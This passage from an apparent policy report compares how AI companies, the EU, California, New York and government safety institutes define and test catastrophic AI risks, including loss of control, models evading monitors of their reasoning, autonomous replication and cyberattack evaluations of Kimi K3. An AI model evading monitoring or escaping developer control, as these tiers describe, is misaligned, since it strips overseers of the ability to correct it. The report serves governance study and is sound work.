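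OpenAI split model autonomy into parts. It kept self-improvement on its main list and moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy to a second list of research categories, whose dangers it studies without setting thresholds. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out something like a serious cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI said its accounts of how these two abilities would lead to harm were not yet mature enough. The break-in at Hugging Face fifteen months later did damage far below OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, but it involved the kind of behaviour the company had set aside for study.

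Anthropic also stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold, and did so earlier. Under its 2023 policy, reaching that threshold triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" instead, which led to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but no longer brought them into force. The company had decided that the ability, at the level it had first described, did not justify them. Anthropic's current thresholds do not include autonomous replication, although the Seoul ministers and the Beijing scientists both singled it out in 2024.

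OpenAI and Anthropic have almost entirely dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from their lists. OpenAI made them a research category, reasoning that the decisive knowledge is classified, that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with these weapons. Anthropic removed both hazards in February 2026, along with its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave no reason, and they guess that it now thinks these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Google DeepMind kept the full CBRN heading in 2025.

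OpenAI's reason concerns the limits of companies, not the hazard itself. A nuclear-armed state could run the tests because it has the clearances and weapons scientists that OpenAI lacks. An international reviewer with staff from many countries probably couldn't, and might have to accept a short verdict from a government laboratory without seeing how the laboratory reached it.

### Would OpenAI's five criteria suit a treaty?

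Companies seldom explain why a hazard is on their list. OpenAI is an exception, and it puts a risk on its main list only if the risk meets all of five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace a path by which frontier AI would cause severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
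- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those people by using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

The severity criterion could go into a treaty almost unchanged, because it gives governments a definite question to dispute, such as whether a given attack would kill thousands. Anthropic's policy is vaguer about severity. The company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. The policy's threshold for new weapons is more definite, since it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

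The fixed date in the fourth criterion avoids the problem of a long run of models that each add a little to the last. But the comparison will become less accurate over time, because laboratory equipment and ordinary software improve too. By 2030, testers who compared a model with the tools of 2021 would credit AI with gains that came from those other improvements. Drafters could fix the date for AI models only, so that testers give the comparison group current equipment but AI models from the fixed date. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons comes close to this, with its example of a world limited to the best models of 2023.

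A company can sensibly limit its thresholds to hazards it can measure, because it can't apply a threshold otherwise, but the same limit would be dangerous in a treaty. It would exclude nuclear weapons, because secrecy prevents good tests, and autonomous replication, because the science is young. A treaty could avoid this by adding a second list, as OpenAI does. The reviewer could act on hazards on the main list and would have to study and report on those on the research list, with a rule for moving hazards between the two. Governments that dislike open-ended mandates would find this easier to accept than a general test, and the treaty wouldn't imply that unmeasured hazards are harmless.

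The timing criterion keeps the list short by excluding slow harms such as the erosion of trust in elections. But it fits OpenAI's own list awkwardly, because a model that speeds up AI research doesn't immediately injure anyone. OpenAI includes self-improvement because an acceleration that is hard to track could be "potentially irremediable", but a government could make a similar argument about mass unemployment. The plausibility criterion excludes even less, since it requires only a path to harm, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to follow it.

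None of OpenAI's five criteria concerns whether the harm crosses a border. OpenAI did not need such a criterion because it is responsible for its models wherever they do harm, but a treaty needs one to separate the international reviewer's work from the national regulator's. Someone must also apply the criteria. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the list and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Under a treaty between states, whoever made that decision would in effect have the power to amend the treaty.

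### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of model capability with levels of protection, and the company committed to pause if it could not put the protection in place in time. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic described a collective action problem in which the danger depends on every developer, and the least careful set the pace if a careful one stops alone. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the weights has moved from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

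The thresholds had also become hard to apply. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to write a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, two weeks before it dropped this threshold, Anthropic (2026) decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it. In the same entry, the company admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

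Its replacement has needed repair twice. Version 3.0 spoke of compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the progress of AI as a whole and not the productivity of its researchers. The policy now explains the arithmetic. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and doubling the pace means two such years in one:

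(3 × 3)² = 81

OpenAI's Critical level requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, so an AI system that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. In July Anthropic added that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. A laboratory whose models did most of its research could therefore stay below Anthropic's threshold for years, provided that other sources of progress declined as fast as the models improved. Anthropic wants to identify when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

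The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published an assessment of the new policy by Williams and Freund, who give their own views. They disliked the policy at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but later came to view it more favourably. The first version of the old promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, while the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. A company that keeps such a promise while planning to use the exception has a reason to argue that its own model adds little risk, so they thought it better to drop the promise openly and publish more. Anthropic now issues a risk report every three to six months that covers its released models and some that it uses only in-house. But Williams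 and Freund objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own performance, and they feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added disclosure.

They also relayed the argument that when crossing a threshold brings expensive safeguards or a pause, the developer has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed. An outside reviewer doesn't pay for the safeguards, so it can be frank, though a member state with a national champion to protect might pressure it. Anthropic likewise writes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

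Anthropic had a practical way to handle the unclear verdict on Opus 4.6, because it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. A reviewer could similarly examine any model that was clearly more capable than the last one it had cleared, and would not need to settle how dangerous the model was before starting. A series of small improvements would still lead to an examination once they added up to a clear difference, because each new model would be compared with the last one examined.

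### Twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) compares the promises of all twelve companies. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, turned risk management practices from aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each framework on how it identifies, analyses and treats risks, and on how the company governs the process.

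Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. SaferAI graded the companies' written policies, not their conduct, against a standard that some of the same researchers had proposed. The scores are also out of date for at least Anthropic, which replaced the graded policy two months later. The ranking deserves less weight than the weaknesses that nearly all the companies shared.

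Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a criterion that directly concerns the thresholds. For Stelling and colleagues, a proper tolerance states both the severity of a harm and its probability, such as no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The frameworks mostly rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. OpenAI puts a number on severity, but it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a probability that would count as sufficient. Two honest judges could therefore disagree about whether the same test results justify releasing a model, and the text would not settle the disagreement.

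Most companies also scored near zero on committing to look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. A mandate that copied their hazard lists would leave out those dangers too.

It is unclear whether anyone could supply the missing probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported, after a workshop with 22 experts, that there was still no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident because they can list the ways a reactor fails and estimate the odds of each step. No such list exists for a general-purpose model. Until someone finds a substitute, a treaty can state severity in numbers, as OpenAI does, and fix the conditions of each test: who the volunteers are, what tools the comparison group has, and how many more volunteers must succeed before the result counts as uplift.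 The companies' thresholds leave most of these conditions unspecified, and a reviewer could set them before there is an agreed way to model the risk.

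## How the EU, California and New York define the gravest AI risks

The European Union, California and New York have each defined the gravest AI risks in law. The EU describes the kind of risk it means but gives no figure for the harm. California and New York set thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage in dollars, but count only harm that comes about in a few listed ways. Lawmakers have less freedom in defining these risks than a company has in deciding what "severe" means in its own safety policy, because a developer facing a fine will dispute the law's wording.

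### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The definition, which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reprints, has three conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
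- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of all these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

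The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models, so what it covers changes as those models improve. Suppose that only the best model of 2026 can break into a bank's network, but dozens of cheaper models can do so by 2028. On a literal reading, the definition would no longer cover this risk, because the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though banks would be in more danger. This keeps the regulator's attention on new abilities, but a treaty that copied the wording could stop covering a hazard just as it became common.

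### Four risks that developers must always assess

The Act's definition doesn't tell a developer what to test for. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, and published the result in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, although signing is not conclusive evidence that they do, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. In the part on safety, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts specified four risks that signatories must always assess:

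- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or use such weapons, or by significantly increasing the damage they could do.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
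- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

This list goes further than the Seoul ministers did in 2024. It adds cyberattacks, names nuclear weapons, includes accidents, and refers to "malicious actors" without excluding states. The definition of manipulation also extends beyond the usual worry about elections and would cover a model that misled a single general or central banker. Testers can measure how many minds a model changes, but they need a further standard to decide which of those changes count as "distortion", the word the definition uses. A public health campaign, for example, also sets out to change what millions of people do.

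Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. They list any that could arise from the model in the areas the Act mentions, taking into account past incidents, near misses and warnings from the Commission's AI Office. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy and concentration of power. Signatories then check each risk against the Act's three conditions and six further characteristics. The six are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops fast, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people or events do disproportionate damage. The Code doesn't specify how many of the six a risk must have or how to weigh them, so two careful companies could produce different lists.

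For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit. It may continue developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. The Code names the hazards but gives no number of deaths or probability. The Seoul ministers also named hazards without setting levels, but the Code requires each company to set its own and report them to a regulator.

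### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had a fifth compulsory risk, "large-scale, illegal discrimination", and gave the example of a model used in automated decisions that treat large numbers of people unlawfully. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional list, alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

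The drafters' legal reason was that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much older and weaker models also discriminate. They also wrote that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection rules. There was also a commercial reason. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) recounts that a participant at a workshop on the Code wanted fewer requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations.

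Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer. The three objected that a risk can be systemic simply because many people use the model. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), adds that some discrimination grows with capability, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. CDT also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Other rules cover a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, but that firm can't fix the model itself.

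In a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society groups disputed the argument that the Code should follow companies' existing safety frameworks. They wrote that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse material.

The drafters' reading fits the Act's grammar better. The Act does name fundamental rights and reach, as the critics said, but both appear in the condition about impact, and a risk must also meet the condition about high-impact capabilities. The final Code kept the four compulsory risks. It lists non-discrimination, privacy and abusive images among the examples that companies must draw on when they compile their own lists, so a company has to consider them but may conclude that they aren't systemic.

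A better reason for an international reviewer to leave out discrimination is that national regulators have a strong reason to act when a model treats their own citizens unlawfully, because the victims live and vote in their country. But this works only if national regulators have the power to examine the model itself, and CDT feared they would not.

### What OpenAI wrote to satisfy the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the Code changes a developer's policy. The company had dropped persuasion from its voluntary list and moved most kinds of autonomy to a research category, but the Code required it to address both again. The version public in May 2026 covers all four specified risks and sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control.

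On loss of control, a model reaches the second tier when its work on long, complex tasks roughly matches an expert's and it can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. But a regulator can test models against them, whereas the voluntary list made such testing possible for loss of control only in the case of self-improvement.

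OpenAI's published summary sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI writes that it is still in the early stages of learning how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true, since influence campaigns depend on who uses a model and for what, but the Code requires measurable tiers for every specified risk. The full version, which the AI Office receives, could include tiers, though OpenAI's description makes this unlikely. The companies that signed the Code have since met in the Commission's taskforce and discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Critics of the third draft wanted discrimination on the compulsory list partly because compulsory risks come with tiers. OpenAI's handling of manipulation suggests that a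 compulsory risk may still lack tiers when nobody knows how to measure it.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

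- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from the lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (broadly, a general-purpose AI model). It does not list manipulation, and a stolen election would count only if it also led to deaths or property loss in one of the listed ways.

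New York's current definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's nearly word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two. The amendment extended the law to smaller disasters by lowering the threshold from 100 people to more than 50, but the law now does less to prevent them. The amendment dropped the yearly outside audit and the ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

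Neither California nor New York now requires approval before a model is released. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, summarise the results when they deploy a model, and report critical safety incidents. Both laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold.

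The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York spent the autumn preparing to enforce it. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state might also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The oversight office opened registration for developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that an Illinois law, SB 315, will also take effect in 2027. A week after registration opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The White House has meanwhile urged Congress to override state AI laws, so the definition's use in two large states doesn't show that the federal government supports it.

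The wording has already spread beyond the two states. OpenAI wrote its governance framework for both California and the EU, and its single definition of systemic risk includes a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Those figures come from the American laws and do not appear in the EU's definition.

### One large attack or a hundred small ones

Imagine an AI agent that attacks hospital computers with no human supervision. In one case, it shuts down the hospitals of a single city, and 200 people die. The damage to property comes to $2 billion. In another case, it carries out 100 separate attacks over a year, ten in each of ten countries, and each one kills 2 people and destroys $20 million of property. The totals are the same:

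100 × 2 = 200 deaths

100 × $20 million = $2 billion

An earlier draft of SB 53 set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState.

| Definition | One attack | 100 attacks in ten countries |
|---|---|---|
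| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, since 200 is more than 50 | No, since each attack is far below both figures |
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | Yes, since 200 is more than 100 | Yes, if the attacks form one scheme or course of conduct |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as cyber offence, without a count | Probably, if the campaign counts as large-scale and affects the EU market |

Neither American law defines "incident". If the agent released one piece of malicious software that spread to 100 hospitals by itself, a court might well treat the attack as a single incident, and the same deaths would count. A developer's duties could therefore depend on how the agent delivered the attack.

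The single-incident rule is a serious flaw for an international body, because it excludes a case in which an international reviewer would be most useful. Each of the ten governments would see 20 deaths spread over a year, and might see no pattern. Only somebody who received reports from all ten could find all 200. Treaty drafters should prefer the earlier Californian wording, but they should at least require that the deaths involve the same model causing harm in the same way within a fixed period. A billion people use AI, so a count of every death in which a popular model played some part would quickly pass 50.

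Whether a definition covers a disaster depends as much on the ways of causing harm it lists as on its numerical thresholds. If a criminal gang directed the agent at each step of the attack on the city, the American definitions would not cover those 200 deaths, because humans supervised the attack and the model did not escape anyone's control, but the EU's definition of cyber offence would. A treaty has little reason to copy the American restriction, since just as many patients would die and the model may have contributed just as much.

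### Wording that a treaty could borrow

California and New York exclude publicly available information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its product by pointing to an open-weight rival. This partly solves the problem of a baseline that rises with each small improvement in AI. But the rule covers only information, and a treaty would need to extend it to practical help, such as carrying out an attack or running laboratory equipment.

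The EU treats small improvements differently, letting a company skip outside evaluation of a new model on a given risk if the model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". That earlier model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, which limits how far a series of small improvements can go unexamined. A similar rule could save an international reviewer with few staff a lot of work.

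Both American laws also set a lower threshold for reporting an incident than for calling it catastrophic. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If the hospital agent had escaped its developer's control, each of the 100 attacks would be reportable even though none was catastrophic. But the governments of the ten countries might not receive those reports. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and does not mention foreign governments. A treaty could keep the lower threshold for reports, require that the reviewer receive them, and use the higher threshold only to decide which models the reviewer may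 judge.

The figures are less suitable. A threshold of 50 is low for a body meant to deal with catastrophes, and OpenAI's voluntary framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A loss of $1 billion is tiny relative to the American economy but exceeds a year's output in Tonga, so drafters could express the loss as a share of the victim country's economy, with a minimum in dollars. The exclusion for the federal government would be worse still in a treaty, because every member would demand the same for itself and the mandate would then cover no government.

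Someone also has to keep the definition up to date. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and their developers. Changing the definition of catastrophic risk requires a new law. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They also backed a call from a group of AI experts for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit. A reviewer with a similar list of risks should expect to need at least that many.

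None of the three laws requires harm to cross a border. California's definition does not specify where the victims must be. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but that condition applies to the model's location, not the harm's. The EU requires a significant impact on its market, and the duty to assess risks "at Union level" suggests a problem larger than a single member state's, but the harm need not pass from one member state to another.

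The EU's test applies to foreign developers who sell there, because it depends on where the effects fall. A treaty could count only the harm outside the developer's own country. If an American company had built the hospital agent and the United States were one of the ten countries attacked, 180 of the 200 deaths would count. If the single attack had struck an American city, none would count, and the American regulator would handle the case. This rule works well for past disasters but is much less useful before release, because an agent that can shut down hospitals in Chicago can probably do the same in Lagos.

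## What government safety institutes test, alone and together

The laws leave most of the testing to developers, but several governments also test frontier models through safety institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU's AI Office both tests models and supervises developers. Singapore, Japan and South Korea also have institutes. An international reviewer would have to take most of its methods from these bodies, and at first it could measure little that they can't.

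### One hazard in common

The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the institute's first two years of testing, lists cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. CAISI's public evaluations are quite different. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. The last three are general abilities, and testing them mainly helps to show how far Chinese developers trail American ones. The evaluation didn't cover weapons, but CAISI may test for them without publishing the results, which a government has good reason to keep secret.

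The EU's nearest equivalent to a list of test categories is the four risks that its Code of Practice requires developers to address. The EU's AI Office was also one of three institutes that ran their own cyber tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore's institute has concentrated on harms from everyday use, such as fraud and leaks of personal information.

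| Category | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests | Tests | Tests, and developers must assess | Helped to analyse joint tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests | Not in its Kimi evaluations | Developers must assess | Not in joint exercises |
| Loss of control | Tests autonomous behaviour | Not in its Kimi evaluations | Developers must assess | Not in joint exercises |
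| Manipulation | Tests human influence | Not in its Kimi evaluations | Developers must assess | Not in joint exercises |
| Fraud, privacy and data leaks | Tests misuse for fraud | Not in its Kimi evaluations | Not compulsory | Leads joint tests |
| Science, mathematics and software | Not a listed category | Tests | Not compulsory | Tested school arithmetic in a joint exercise |

Cyberattacks are the only hazard on which all four institutes have published work. In 2024 the Seoul ministers named weapons and the evasion of human oversight, but not cyberattacks. The overlap in the institutes' work probably reflects what is easy to test more than what governments fear most. A tester can build a cyber task from ordinary software, run it on a rented computer and use a program to check whether the break-in worked. Testing whether a model can help with weapons requires scarce specialists and often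 secret knowledge.

### How Kimi K3 got its scores

A category such as "cyberattacks" is too broad to test directly. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and only then choose tasks and something to compare the results with. It was published in July 2026 as the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), to which all four institutes belong. An evaluation from the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows these steps in practice. The two institutes published their results for Kimi K3, then Moonshot's newest model, on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to make the weights public.

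They reduced the category to two skills and chose a task set for each. The first skill was writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack a system. For this they chose ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University, all based on real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The second skill was carrying out a whole attack, for which they used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an attacker who already has a foothold needs 32 steps to finish.

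One baseline for the simulated network was a human expert, who would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On both task sets, the institutes also compared K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. They switched off the American models' safeguards to see the most those models could do.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, including credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the simulated network, K3 got to step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had completed it six and seven times.

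UK AISI and CAISI then judged that K3 was well behind the leading models but could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone told it to and gave it access. They added that the simulation was easier than a real network because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route that could be completed. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

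K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can complete the attack, but not how often it would. By the usual statistical method, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

### Three exercises and no weapons

NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Four member countries, including the United States, did not sign the September 2026 call for an international institution.

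The members have published three joint exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on school arithmetic and reading comprehension, and the Americans added questions in 14 languages. The exercise didn't test dangerous capabilities, because its aim was to find out whether the three institutes would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore initially measured 89.9% on arithmetic and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and extracted the answers differently. After they corrected this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. On reading comprehension, the institutes deliberately wrote their own instructions for the model, and differences in test setup led to scores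 ranging from 73.3 to 82.7 on the same questions.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a larger exercise in February 2025. It covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) in ten languages, along with cyber tasks. AI models marked the answers, and their results were fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found mistakes in the marking, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

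The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of the two agents in the fraud and leaks tests behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language. The highest rates in the earlier exercise, which used conversations, were about 99%. The two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. In the cyberattack tests, the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so those faults may have caused some of the failures. One of the two models did worse when testers raised its temperature, a setting that makes answers more random. The full report, *Improving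 Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), identifies this model as Model E, but the UK summary identifies it as Model F.

None of the three exercises covered biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no later exercise in the published record. They also found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether the two countries had wanted a larger role. If an international reviewer were organised this way, every member would take part, but only a few would have the evidence.

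*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that an international AI agency should grow out of this network. The members have since learned much about making their results comparable, which such an agency would need. But their joint guidance covers only automated tests. It leaves out studies of human uplift, which a reviewer would need to judge help with weapons. It also leaves out tests of what a model tends to do unprompted and most of the special problems of testing agents, and a reviewer would need guidance on both to judge loss of control.

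### Why a score is not a threshold

UK AISI and CAISI did not say whether Moonshot should publish K3's weights, and no agreed rule required them to. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results from its guidance. In February 2025, its members had warned readers not to treat their results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. A test category establishes which ability to measure, but not what level of that ability should trigger a duty or what the duty should be. Governments have not agreed on either since the Seoul summit.

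Suppose a treaty required states to convene over any model that "can complete The Last Ones". K3 crosses this threshold if one success is enough, but not if a model must succeed in most of its attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1, this comes to 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, which favours the stricter rule. But a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders and end the attack. The choice of rule affects many results. Seah and colleagues tested two models on a set of 79 cyber tasks and found that each succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in about half the tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other).

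The drafters would also have to set how much computing the model may use during the test. K3 had a limit of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. In the 2025 exercise, doubling a much smaller limit made almost no difference. But in 2026 UK AISI reported that raising the limits changed both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. A limit that was high enough for one generation of models could therefore be too low to show what the next can do.

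The institutes' main finding on K3 was that it was significantly below the frontier. That comparison can't serve as a threshold because the frontier moves. UK AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A model can therefore be well behind the leading models and still be as capable as one that alarmed governments half a year before.

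The most useful advice on this point comes from France's institute, and is summarised in UK AISI's account of the network's July meeting. Before testing, evaluators should settle what decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. A reviewer could, for example, announce that any model that completes the simulated network in five of ten attempts, within 100 million tokens and with its safeguards off, must go before member states prior to release. The choice of five is arbitrary, as are many choices in developers' own thresholds. But developers would know the rule in advance, and a government could not change the threshold after seeing whose model had crossed it.

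### Tests that states may not share

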